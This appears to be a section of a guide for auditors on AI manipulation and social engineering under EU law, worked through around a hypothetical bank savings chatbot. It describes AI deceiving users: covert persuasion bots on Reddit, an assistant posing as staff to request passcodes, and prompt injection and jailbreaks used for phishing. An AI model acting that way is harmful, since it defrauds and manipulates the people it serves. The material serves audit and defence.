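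The argument about realism cannot justify everything the researchers did, though it has some force because real propagandists do not announce themselves. The researchers could have tested AI arguments without inventing a rape survivor. Profiling users also added almost nothing to the replies' persuasiveness. Replies earned a delta 18% of the time with a profile and 17% without one, compared with about 3% for human replies. These figures are uncertain because the researchers discarded posts that users later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061.

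The university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before experiments. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish. One of them told a colleague that they were receiving dozens of death threats.

A similar experiment in the EU might qualify for the AI Act's scientific research exclusion, but an auditor should not treat that exclusion as ethical approval.

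### Consent in laboratory studies

Laboratory researchers usually tell participants that some information will be withheld. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, the researchers told participants that they would discuss a fictional situation with an AI, that the content might be mildly persuasive or emotionally charged, and that they would not be given every detail at the start. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the chatbot's hidden incentive and explained the study in full.

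Participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues consented without learning whether their partner was a person or an AI. An Oxford ethics committee and a board at the UK AI Security Institute had approved the research. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the researchers revealed the persuader's identity at the end, along with the correct answers to every question except the forecasts.

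If a test may leave people with false beliefs, the debriefing has to correct those beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the consent form warned that information might be inaccurate. Everyone who had talked to an AI promoting a conspiracy theory then completed a corrective debriefing, and corrections reversed the new false beliefs. Without such a debriefing, the influence may last. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that presented social media favourably shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

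Their main experiment is the best evidence against the Zurich researchers' claim that participants had to be unaware of the experiment. Participants agreed in advance that they might see persuasive content, and the chatbot could still argue covertly. This was less realistic than the Reddit experiment because people knew they were in a study, but it also allowed researchers to follow them for weeks.

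The savings auditor could tell participants: "This chatbot may try to influence your choice. We will explain the rest at the end. The money is not real." The debriefing is harder to time, because the bank wants to know whether buyers remember the withdrawal terms a week later, and a full explanation on the day would teach them the answer. Waiting a week is reasonable if the product has an invented name, so that nobody can buy the real one in the meantime. Anyone who is upset or leaves early should get the explanation immediately.

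### Simulated phishing

In a phishing simulation, an employer or researcher sends a harmless imitation of a scam email to see who clicks. Employers usually tell staff that such tests happen, but not when. They rarely ask each person for consent, which would mean little anyway because it is difficult to refuse an employer. Good aftercare includes an immediate explanation, a person to talk to, and a promise that a click won't lead to punishment. The test should not store real passwords, and managers don't need to know who clicked.

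The choice of bait also matters. In December 2020 the web company GoDaddy sent staff a fake offer of a $650 holiday bonus, and in August 2024 the University of California, Santa Cruz sent a fake warning about an Ebola case on campus. Both apologised. Criminals do use such messages, but a fake parcel notice can test many of the same habits. An organisation that uses only mild bait learns less about how people react when they are frightened or desperate for money.

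Evidence of distress is limited and consists largely of complaints. For *Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2007), researchers at Indiana University sent students emails that seemed to come from friends, and told them about the experiment only afterwards. About 1.7% complained, and 0.4% asked the researchers not to use their data. Some called the study unethical. Actual distress may have been higher, because people who feel foolish often keep quiet. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) found that training barely reduced later failures, so people who click seem to benefit little. An employer therefore can't easily justify a cruel test as training.

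Older volunteers have no employer who can give notice on their behalf, so researchers should get their individual consent. Volunteers can agree to "a study of how you use email, including some details we will explain later", and researchers should debrief them fully afterward. Aftercare should be private, because a person may not want their children to know that they clicked. Researchers could also call later to check whether volunteers have become so wary that they ignore genuine messages from their bank. Someone who has already lost money to fraud may find even a harmless simulation distressing, so researchers should ask about past losses before enrolling anyone. There is little evidence about lasting distress or benefit in this group.

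### When a realistic test would be wrong

Nobody should test the savings assistant by letting it talk a bereaved 80-year-old into a real five-year contract. The auditor has several safer options, but each weakens the evidence in some way.

| Option | Example | Cost in validity |
|---|---|---|
| Lower stakes | Participants invest a €5 bonus | People may take risks with €5 that they wouldn't take with €24,000 |
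| Hypothetical choices | Participants advise an invented customer | They may give sensible advice that they wouldn't follow themselves |
| Existing data | Compare purchases before and after the bank changed the sales instructions | Interest rates or customers may have changed at the same time |
| Simulated users | A program plays a grieving customer | Shows what the assistant tries, but not how a person would react |
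| Less pressure | Half of the live customers, chosen at random, get the neutral version | Measures the current version only, and the other half still face it |

Jaidka and Ahmed learned a good deal about the Zurich bots' tactics from an existing archive of comments, without exposing anyone to the bots again. But the archive does not record which model or condition produced each comment, so researchers cannot tell from it which method led to which tactics. Simulated users are the best choice for the most dangerous conversations, such as those involving suicidal teenagers, where no result would justify using real children.

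For a system already in use, the best trial is often one that reduces the pressure on customers, because none of them then faces more than they would have otherwise. Customers should still know about the experiment and be able to opt out, and a sentence buried in the bank's terms is not informed consent.

The auditor also needs a rule for stopping the test early. If early results show that the usual version is harming customers, continuing the test to get a narrower confidence interval would mean knowingly harming more of them. The bank could agree in advance to have an independent reviewer check purchases and complaints every week, and to move everyone to the neutral version if the reviewer finds serious harm. It could also agree to cancel any purchase made during the trial without a penalty.

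## Testing for social-engineering risk

A chatbot can also cost customers their savings by helping someone trick them out of a passcode. AI can be involved in social engineering in three ways, and an auditor has to examine each separately because different rules apply and different people can prevent the harm:

- A criminal uses AI to deceive victims, for example by cloning a grandson's voice.
- An AI system deceives the person it serves, for example when the savings assistant claims to be a member of the bank's staff and asks for a passcode.
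- Outsiders deceive a developer's employees, or an AI agent, to get into a system.

Phishing, the most familiar form of social engineering, uses a message that seems to come from a trusted sender to get someone to open a link, reveal a password or send money. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person. Voice phishing uses a telephone call.

### Reported losses

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts about a million complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center and $20.9 billion in losses, 26% more than in 2024. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million of the losses, or about 4%.

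| Type of fraud | All reported losses | Losses of people aged 60 and over | Losses in complaints that mentioned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $3.52 billion | $632 million |
| Business email compromise (posing as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment) | $3.05 billion | $568 million | $30 million |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2.13 billion | $1.04 billion | $19 million |
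| Romance and false friendship | $929 million | $584 million | $19 million |
| Posing as a government body | $798 million | $413 million | $7 million |
| All types, including others | $20.88 billion | $7.75 billion | $893 million |

Investment scams made up most of the AI-related losses. "Distress" scams, in which criminals can use a cloned voice to imitate a relative in trouble, accounted for only a little over $5 million. The real figures are probably higher because, according to the FBI, many victims don't realise AI was involved. But a complaint that mentions AI doesn't show that the fraud would have failed without it.

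People aged 60 and over lost the most, filing 14% of the AI-related complaints but reporting 39% of the losses, an average of about $112,000 each. Their losses to all types of fraud rose by 59% in a year.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reports that people lost $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. It received more than a million reports of these scams that year. Among criminals posing as businesses, those posing as banks took the most money. Some of the costliest scams begin with a fake security alert that leads the victim to move money to "protect" it. The FTC's totals overlap with the FBI's, so adding them together would count some cases twice.

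### Criminals who use AI

Criminal law already covers this case. In the United States, a scheme to obtain money by false pretences over the phone or the internet is wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison even if the scheme fails. In the EU, fraud falls mainly under national criminal law. Prosecutors don't have to show that the fraudster used AI.

The AI Act's ban on manipulation can also apply. Fraudsters cannot rely on the exemption for personal use, even if they earn nothing, because the European Commission does not regard criminal activity as purely personal. The Commission gives a chatbot that poses as a relative as an example of a deceptive technique, and impersonating someone may also count as evidence of an objective to distort behaviour. The ban can apply even if there is only one victim, provided that person's loss is significant.

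Scams that exploit older people's reduced cognitive capacity can fall under Article 5(1)(b) instead, and the European Commission gives deceptive personalised offers as an example. The victim's age alone may not determine which ban applies. If a fraudster targets people over 70 because they tend to have grandchildren and savings, and the same cloned voice might fool a 45-year-old parent, the case fits Article 5(1)(a) better.

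The ban adds little against fraudsters who already risk prison, but it also applies to the companies that supply their tools, and it is more useful against those companies. The European Commission expects them to have safeguards against foreseeable misuse and to act if they learn that a particular customer is misusing the system. They do not have to monitor all their customers.

Some uses probably fall outside the ban. If a fraudster asks a chatbot only to draft an email and then sends it himself, it is debatable whether the chatbot has "deployed" a deceptive technique. A supplier that took reasonable precautions may not be responsible for a fraudster who got around them. A criminal can also run a downloaded model on his own computer, where its developer can't see or stop him.

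Phishing simulations for training are normally outside the ban. The European Commission accepts that they may exploit cognitive biases without people's knowledge, but it considers the effect temporary and educational and thinks significant harm is unlikely. This reasoning would not apply to a company whose simulation collected and leaked real passwords.

#### The US Impersonation Rule

Under the Impersonation Rule it adopted in 2024, the FTC can sue people who pose as government agencies or businesses, recover victims' money and seek civil penalties. It has brought a dozen cases and obtained more than $70 million for consumers, about 2% of what people reported losing to imposters in 2025 alone.

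Part of the reason is that courts can reach a company with an office more easily than a criminal abroad. The FTC's cases in 2025 included businesses that sold health insurance or debt relief under false pretences. By contrast, cryptocurrency investment scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI attributes them largely to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run them.

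The FTC's rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies would cover a scammer who used a cloned voice to pose as a victim's bank, but not one who used it to pose as her grandson. In 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals. An auditor should check whether the FTC has adopted that proposal before relying on it.

### AI systems that deceive their own users

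Suppose a customer can't log in, and the savings assistant claims to be a human on the security team and asks for her passcode. No criminal is involved, and nobody at the bank told the assistant to do this.

The assistant's claim to be human conflicts with the purpose of the disclosure duty in Article 50, and it could also be a deceptive technique under Article 5. But the passcode in the chat log hasn't yet harmed the customer, so the auditor would struggle to show significant harm unless someone was reasonably likely to misuse the passcode.

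Data protection law fits this case better, because the bank may collect only the personal data it needs and must keep that data secure. Criminal fraud generally requires intent, so the assistant's mistake would probably not be a crime. The Impersonation Rule doesn't apply either, since the assistant belongs to the bank.

A bank chatbot that asks for passcodes may do its worst harm later, when a customer who has learned that banks ask for them gives one to a criminal. The chatbot also contradicts "Never Ever", a campaign that the FTC and other US agencies ran in June 2026 to teach people what real businesses and government bodies will never do. None of these rules clearly makes the bank responsible for the customer's later loss.

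### Outsiders who deceive staff or AI agents

The security appendix of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* treats social engineering as a threat to the developer. Signatories must reduce the risk that outsiders trick their staff, and the listed measure is filtering emails for suspicious links, attachments and other phishing attempts. Other measures include multi-factor authentication and red-teaming, in which a company has experts attack its defences. These measures mainly protect unreleased models from theft. An email filter can't stop a phone call in a cloned voice, so an auditor should ask whether the red team tested attacks by phone.

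Outsiders can deceive an AI agent too, by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) cites a public challenge in which attackers eventually defeated every defence tested on an AI email assistant.

The manipulation ban does not fit an attack on an agent, because the attacker distorts a machine's behaviour rather than a person's. It could still apply if the hijacked agent then deceived its user. Some countries' criminal laws addressed the deception of machines long before chatbots. German law has a separate offence of computer fraud, because ordinary fraud requires that a person be deceived. The UK's Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements made to a machine.

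EU banks must also comply with the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025 and requires them to train staff in security and test their systems. The Act doesn't protect a person whose AI shopping agent pays a fraudster. Her right to a refund may depend on whether she "authorised" the payment, and it is unclear how that word applies when an agent acts for her.

### Fraud against one person and fraud at scale

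The AI Act's ban can cover the deception of one pensioner, but the manipulation risk in the Code of Practice generally does not, because it is limited to large populations and high-stakes decision-makers. The Code's cyber risk doesn't cover this case either. It concerns "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure, and a fraudster who persuades a pensioner to make a bank transfer may not have attacked a computer.

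The same fraud can fall within the manipulation risk if it is repeated on enough people. A campaign that held personalised conversations with 200,000 pensioners would target a large population in any ordinary sense. The cyber risk fits less well because, although its definition includes help with scaling up attacks, a simple scam is hardly a sophisticated cyber-attack.

The Code also requires developers to look for systemic risks beyond the four it specifies, and it lists risks to economic security among its examples. But a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a developer could fairly object that scam emails don't qualify, because much weaker models can write convincing ones. That objection is less persuasive for a system that can hold a believable phone conversation for an hour.

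Fraud against an isolated victim therefore fits neither of the Code's two risks, while the same fraud repeated often enough is probably a manipulation risk. The Code sets no threshold for how often, but an auditor can estimate the total effect. Suppose a model raised a scam's success from 2 victims to 3 for every 10,000 people contacted. No ordinary trial could detect such a small increase, but a campaign that reached 5 million people would have 500 more victims.

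NIST's generative AI profile has no such scale requirement. Its information security section covers prompt injection and lists phishing among the attacks that generative AI could make easier. Its "human-AI configuration" risk comes closest to the case of a chatbot that passes for a person. The profile is a good source of test topics for all three cases, but it does not set a pass mark.

### What the phishing experiments found

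The best-known early result comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers divided 101 participants into four groups and sent each a different type of phishing email. In the group that received generic emails, 12% clicked on a link, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for AI-written emails, and 56% for AI-written emails produced with human help.

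The study had only about 25 people in each group. That was enough to show that personalised emails worked better than generic ones, but not that AI did as well as the experts, because the uncertainty in that comparison is almost 30 percentage points in either direction. Even if AI only matched the experts, that would be worrying, because a program can write to thousands of people in the time an expert needs to write to a few.

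#### Older people

Heiding and Lermen then tested AI-written phishing on 108 older volunteers in California. Each received one to three emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked a link. Given the small sample, the true rate among similar people could be from about 6% to 18%.

The volunteers had agreed to a study about emails and received several within a few days, so they may have been more careful than usual. But a click alone does not cost anyone money. No comparison group received emails written by people, so the study cannot show how much AI added.

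The differences between models are uncertain too. Recipients clicked on 8 of 91 emails written by Meta's model and none of the 33 written by OpenAI's. Zero clicks in 33 emails is compatible with a true click rate of almost 9%, about the rate observed for Meta's model.

An 11% click rate is hard to interpret alone because click rates depend heavily on the message. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a paper on simulated phishing, summarises a 2017 experiment in which Goel, Williams and Dincelli sent imitation phishing emails to 7,225 students. On average, 13.3% clicked, but 37.3% did when the message threatened their course registration. The paper also summarises a study of nine simulated phishing emails sent to about 62,000 employees of a British public body, which found that appeals to authority raised click rates more than urgency did. An AI system could therefore look dangerous or harmless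 depending on which message the tester chose.

#### Suspicion instead of clicks

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) examines emails that a language model personalises from a target's public social media posts. The researchers considered it ethically problematic to send these emails to the targets, so they studied how suspicious the emails seemed to study participants instead. Each participant saw two harmless emails and three phishing emails, which were AI-written for one group and real for the other. The researchers randomised the order of the emails, and participants did not know that the study was about AI.

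This design puts nobody at risk, but people rating emails in a survey are more attentive than people rushing to clear their inbox. The comparison may also favour the AI because the real emails came from an industry database of reported phishing, which is likely to miss those nobody recognised as fraud.

#### Cloned voices

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners took a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80% of the time and recognised AI voices as artificial only about 60% of the time. But the study used short recordings, and nobody asked the listeners for money. A grandparent frightened by a scam call might be easier to fool, or might ask a question that the caller couldn't answer.

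The risk from an automated caller depends on how it converses as well as how it sounds. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), Figueiredo and colleagues had 240 participants talk to an automated caller. Many revealed sensitive information, including some whom the researchers had explicitly warned about such calls. A bank therefore shouldn't rely on warnings alone to protect its customers.

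### What an audit should measure

#### Refusals

An auditor can ask a model for help with fraud and count how often it refuses. Heiding and Lermen tested six models this way, sending each model ten requests of each of four kinds, for 240 requests in total. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were the least likely to help. The other four each complied with at least 70% of the requests in at least one category. Another language model judged the answers and counted a usable scam message as a failure even if the answer called it educational.

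All six models are now more than a year old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The test also used only ten requests of each kind, so a model that refused all ten could still comply with about a quarter of such requests.

A model with a high refusal rate may also be refusing legitimate requests. Heiding and Lermen acknowledge that malicious and legitimate messages can be identical, and one of their four kinds of request never mentioned a crime. A real grandchild may need help writing to ask a grandparent for money, and a bank's fraud team may need examples of fraudulent messages for training. The auditor should therefore also count how often the model refuses legitimate requests.

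#### Added success over existing tools

Criminals defrauded people long before language models existed, so an audit should measure how much the system adds to what they could already do. An auditor could compare emails written with the system against emails that equally skilled people write with a search engine and an older, freely available model. The auditor should assign participants to the groups at random, and whoever records the results should not know which group each email came from.

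The emails in both groups should also be comparable. NIST's Phish Scale can help by rating how hard a phishing email is to spot, based on its visible warning signs and how well its story fits the recipient's situation. The auditor should rate the emails in both groups but not force the ratings to match exactly, since more believable emails may be what the AI adds.

Such a trial needs more people than most published studies have had. Showing that AI raised older people's click rate from 6% to 11% would take about 480 people in each group at the usual 80% power. A trial could instead test an organisation's employees. Heiding and Lermen cite a 2025 study by Weinz and colleagues that compared traditional and AI-written phishing in three organisations.

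Getting a victim to click is only the first step in a fraud. In the FBI's figures, the average loss per complaint was about $1,100 for phishing and spoofing but about $123,000 for business email compromise, in which a criminal may have to keep up the deception for much longer. An auditor should therefore also test whether the system can sustain a deceptive conversation, and record how much time and money it would save a criminal.

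#### Safeguards in use

Refusing harmful requests is only one safeguard. The Code of Practice requires developers to test whether their safeguards work as planned, whether people have got around them, and how likely the safeguards are to become less effective. For a live service, an auditor can ask how many fraudulent accounts the company closed, how long each had been active, and how many the company learned about only from victims or the police.

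Heiding and Lermen report that OpenAI says it has disrupted more than forty malicious networks. This shows that the company looks for misuse, but not what share of it the company finds. Heiding and Lermen consider such voluntary efforts inconsistent and suggest making them mandatory, with possible liability for losses that result from inadequate safeguards. The case for liability is strongest where a company ignored repeated reports about the same account, and weaker where a criminal used a chatbot once to correct spelling.

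The most effective safeguard may be outside the AI system. One of the older volunteers who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction. An auditor of the savings assistant should also check whether the bank delays unusual transfers and how easily customers can reach a real employee on a number they already know.

### The savings assistant's 200 attempts

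Suppose the auditor tries 200 times to get the assistant to pose as bank staff or request a password, and it never does either. The auditor defined failure before testing, so that "we will never ask for your password" doesn't count as a request for one.

The 3/*n* rule from the bank's risk register puts the limit at about 1.5%. More exactly, if the assistant's true failure rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is:

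*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.0149, or about 1.5%

The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1.5%. An assistant that failed in 1% of attempts would still have a 13% chance of passing.

| Attempts without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance that an assistant that fails 1 time in 100 would pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 82% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% |
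| 200 | 1.5% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Less than 0.01% |

The 1.5% figure applies only to attempts like those in the test. Most of the assistant's 400,000 monthly users never say anything that might trigger such a failure, so it would be wrong to conclude that the assistant could deceive 6,000 of them. If 1,000 conversations a month resembled the auditor's attempts, there could be up to about 15 failures.

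The attempts also have to differ. If the auditor wrote 20 scenarios and reworded each one ten times, and all versions of a scenario succeeded or failed together, the test would be no more informative than 20 attempts. The failure rate could then be as high as 14%. A better test would use many different scenarios, such as customers who can't log in, customers who ask whether they are talking to a person, and documents from outsiders that contain hidden instructions. With 50 attempts of each kind, the auditor could rule out only failure rates above about 6% for that kind.

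Attackers can also try repeatedly. At a failure rate of 1.5%, someone who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 53% chance of at least one success. The auditor should therefore check whether the bank notices and blocks repeated attempts.

Testing alone would be an expensive way to show that such failures are extremely rare. The bank could instead move every login to a separate page, remove anything that looks like a passcode before it reaches the assistant, and block any reply that asks for one. The auditor would then test those controls, including with passcodes typed as words or split across two messages.

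## Presenting the evidence to a regulator

The auditor of the savings assistant now has thousands of transcripts, the bank's internal documents, and the results of a trial and of 200 unsuccessful attempts to make the assistant pose as staff or ask for a password. An authority would still have to work out which evidence is relevant to which legal condition. The AI Act does not prescribe an evidence file for cases under the manipulation ban, so the auditor has to design one.

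Under the 2026 amendments, a national authority that asks the AI Office to examine a system must name the company, describe the facts, identify the provisions at issue, and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for its suspicion, including any negative effects, according to the official text on the Future of Life Institute's website. An auditor could cover the same points on the first page and put the supporting evidence after it.

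### What belongs in the file

| Item | Contents for the savings assistant | Legal condition it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Version record | Dates, underlying models, system prompts, and who could change them | Someone supplied or used the system |
| Objectives and design records | Sales targets, commission terms, training rewards, minutes of design meetings | Distortion was an objective, or the technique was purposeful |
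| Test results and methods | Test plan, trial data, transcripts, reviewers' instructions | The system used a prohibited technique, and it distorted decisions |
| Evidence from real use | Logs, purchases, complaints, near misses | The technique reached customers, and harm occurred or was likely |
| Harm estimate | Number of people, size of losses, source of each figure | The harm is significant |
| Preventive measures | Safeguards, tests of those safeguards, changes after complaints | The manipulation was more than incidental, and the bank could have foreseen the harm |
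| Statement of uncertainty | Error margins, missing data, other explanations | All of them, especially the causal link |

Design records are hard to interpret without dates and context. If the bank added "remind customers what matters to them" to the system prompt on 3 March, the line could be innocent. But if an email from the same week reported that customers who mention their children buy more often, the line would look like an instruction to exploit customers' feelings. The file should contain both records, along with any evidence that favours the bank, such as the minutes of a meeting that rejected a more frightening script.

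A regulator should be able to repeat the auditor's analysis, which requires the dated test plan, the exact questions, the data with names removed, and the number of people who dropped out of each group. If 200 people left the assistant's group out of annoyance and 20 left the other, the groups would no longer be alike. The auditor should also report every outcome measured, because even if the assistant had no effect, about one in 20 outcomes would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level.

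Complaint counts should be reported alongside the number of buyers. If 20,000 users a month ask the assistant where to put their savings and 36% of them buy the commission product, 40 complaints would come from about 7,200 buyers. The count would still miss customers who never realised that the assistant had pressured them and those who haven't yet tried to withdraw their money.

The file should also count near misses, which are events that could have harmed someone but didn't. For example, a customer might commit €24,000 after repeated appeals to her fears, then cancel two days later because her daughter has read the terms. She loses nothing, but the ban covers harm that is reasonably likely, and other customers may not have anyone to read the terms for them.

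A safeguard counts for more if the bank can prove that it works. Suppose the bank installs a filter to block messages that bring up again a fear the customer has disclosed. The auditor could plant 60 such messages in test conversations. If the filter blocked all 60, the auditor could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5% of similar messages. The auditor should then check that the same filter was running in conversations with real customers. A fall in complaints after the bank installed the filter would be weaker evidence, because sales may have fallen at the same time.

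The statement of uncertainty should list every assumption, every document the bank refused to provide, and the most plausible innocent explanation for each finding. It should be complete even though the losing side will quote it, because an authority that discovers a gap on its own will trust the rest of the file less. A company also risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its turnover if it answers an authority's request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the bank lost a month of logs, it is therefore safer admitting this than guessing what they contained.

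### Reporting serious incidents

Some evidence has to reach the authorities long before an audit is complete. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The initial report must cover, as far as the developer knows:

- when the incident started and ended
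- the harm, and who suffered it
- the chain of events that led to it
- which model was involved, and what material shows its involvement
- what the developer has done or intends to do
- what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do.

The developer must later add a root-cause analysis that covers the model's outputs, the inputs that contributed to them, and any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. The developer must also describe related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses.

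The deadline depends on the kind of incident. It runs from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of the model itself | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
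| Serious harm to mental or physical health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The developer needs only a reasonable suspicion that its model caused the harm, not proof. For example, a chatbot might encourage a user's extreme dieting until she needs hospital treatment. If the developer learned of its model's involvement on 20 March, its initial report would be due by 4 April. It would then have to send an update at least every four weeks until the incident was resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

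These rules fit manipulation imperfectly. The chain of events may be three months of conversation. The company running the chatbot holds the record of it, and the model's developer may never see it. Developers must therefore make it easier for such companies, and for users, to report incidents to them or to the authorities. They must also start tracking relevant information before anything goes wrong, since companies may otherwise overwrite it before anyone knows it matters.

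Financial harm is a larger gap. The 15-day category includes serious harm to property but doesn't mention losing money, so a developer could argue that a pensioner's withdrawal penalty is not a serious incident. If the bank found that its assistant had frightened customers into buying, neither the Code nor the AI Act's incident rules would require it to tell the developer or an authority. The Code places no reporting duty on the bank, and the Act's incident rules cover high-risk systems, which the savings assistant is not.

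Developers must keep their incident records for at least five years after writing them or after the incident, whichever is later. They must keep descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after release. The bank would be wise to keep its own records for a similar period, because a customer who signs up for its five-year product in December 2026 may not discover the cost until 2031, and an authority would then want to know what the assistant had told her. Data protection law requires the bank to delete personal data it no longer needs, so the bank should replace names with codes where it can and record why it chose the retention period.

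### From an effect to a harm

The savings assistant's trial found a rise in purchases of 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 10.1. This measures a change in decisions. To estimate the harm, the auditor has to work out how many customers the change affects and what it costs them.

With 20,000 users a month asking where to put their savings, the best estimate is:

20,000 × 0.06 = 1,200 extra buyers

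The interval runs from about 380 to 2,020. If one in ten of the extra buyers has to withdraw early and each of them loses €3,000, the loss is:

1,200 × 0.10 × €3,000 = €360,000

One month's sales would therefore cost 120 people €3,000 each, though some would lose the money only when they withdrew years later. If the assistant kept selling at the same rate, each further month would add €360,000 to the eventual losses.

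| Figure | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Users who ask about savings each month | 20,000 | Assumed here; the auditor could count them in the logs |
| Rise in purchases | 6 points (1.9 to 10.1) | Measured in the trial, but assumed to hold for real customers |
| Extra buyers | 1,200 (380 to 2,020) | Calculated |
| Share of extra buyers who withdraw early | 1 in 10 | Assumed |
| Loss per early withdrawal | €3,000 | Assumed |
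| People who lose money, and their total loss | 120 people, €360,000 | Calculated |

The trial's interval alone would give a total between €114,000 and €606,000. That range is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty in the assumed figures. If between 5% and 20% of extra buyers withdrew early and each lost between €1,000 and €5,000, the total could be from €19,000 to about €2 million. The assumptions widen the range by a factor of 20, while the trial's uncertainty widens it by a factor of about five. Better information about withdrawals would therefore improve the estimate more than a bigger trial would.

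#### Replacing the assumptions

The bank's account records show how many buyers withdraw early, but that rate may not apply to the extra buyers. People who buy only because the assistant frightened them may have thought less about next year's bills than people who wanted the product anyway. The auditor can't examine the extra buyers separately, because nobody knows which ones they are.

A live trial could avoid this problem if half the customers, chosen at random, got the neutral version. The auditor would then compare early withdrawals among everyone in each group, including those who bought nothing. Suppose 36 of every 100 customers buy after using the normal assistant and 8% of those buyers withdraw early, which makes 2.88 early withdrawals per 100 customers. If 30 of every 100 buy after using the neutral version and 7.6% of them withdraw early, that makes 2.28. The difference is 0.6 per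 100 customers, or 120 per 20,000.

This is the same harm as in the first estimate, but an auditor who compared only the withdrawal rates among buyers, 8% and 7.6%, could easily miss it. Detecting the difference with the usual 80% power would take about 10,900 customers per group. The assistant would serve that many in a little over a month, but the auditor would then have to wait for people to withdraw their money.

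The loss per person should also be a net figure. If a customer paid a €3,400 penalty but had earned €400 more interest than she would have elsewhere, she lost €3,000.

#### Why the total does not settle significance

A total loss of €360,000 could mean that 120 people lost €3,000 each or that 72,000 people lost €5 each, and only the first case is likely to involve significant harm. A €3,000 loss may also be a tenth of one customer's savings and a hundredth of another's. The file should therefore show how the losses are distributed, including how many people lost more than a chosen share of their savings.

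The bank may reply that most customers gained. If the other 1,080 extra buyers each ended up €400 better off, their gains would come to €432,000, more than the total loss. Those gains would be relevant to whether the product is good, but they would not obviously defeat a case under Article 5, which requires significant harm to a person or group and does not mention subtracting other people's gains. The Commission's example of the chatbot that helps smokers quit is different because the people who bear the discomfort also get the benefit.

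The total also doesn't show that the assistant manipulated anyone, but it becomes more useful when an authority has found a breach and is setting a fine. The authority must then consider how many people the breach affected, how much damage they suffered and what the company gained, so the auditor should put the bank's commission on the 1,200 extra sales next to the customers' losses.

### Who acts on the file

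A national market surveillance authority would normally oversee the savings assistant, because the bank built it on another company's model. The authority can act on its own initiative or after a complaint, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* note that any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach may complain. A customer or consumer group could therefore start a case even if the bank kept its audit private.

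The responsible national authority would depend on the country. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Ireland's draft law of February 2026 would have the Central Bank of Ireland enforce the bans in the financial services it regulates, while other bodies would cover workplaces and online platforms. A financial supervisor would understand early withdrawal penalties better than most, but may never have assessed an experiment on persuasion. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports concerns that this decentralised arrangement could lead to uneven enforcement. Like data protection law, the AI Act has a system for coordinating cases that cross borders. If a case has effects in other member states, the authority must inform them and the Commission, which can ultimately decide whether the practice falls under the ban.

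National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days, as JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) explains. For the savings assistant, a correction might mean removing the sales instructions. The bank could do that in an afternoon, but the change would not compensate the customers.

*Chapter XII* of the European Union's AI Act sets the maximum fine for a banned practice at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so a bank with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever amount is lower. No cases have been decided, so there is no way to tell what a typical fine would be.

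#### When the AI Office enforces the ban

Some cases of manipulation would go to the AI Office instead, including any that involve ChatGPT, because OpenAI developed both ChatGPT and the model it runs on. A national authority that suspected ChatGPT of manipulating people would have to ask the AI Office to assess the matter, and the Office would have up to four months to say whether it would act.

A bank that trained its own model could also come under the AI Office. The 2026 amendments make an exception for financial institutions, but only for systems covered by Article 74(6) of the Act, which concerns high-risk systems. The savings assistant isn't high-risk, so on a literal reading it would move from a financial supervisor to the AI Office if the bank replaced the supplier's model with its own. The legislators probably didn't intend this.

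The amendments give the AI Office wide powers over these systems. It can:

- order a company to give it access to a system and explain how it works
- order a company to keep relevant data and documents
- enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms
- appoint independent experts and auditors to help it.

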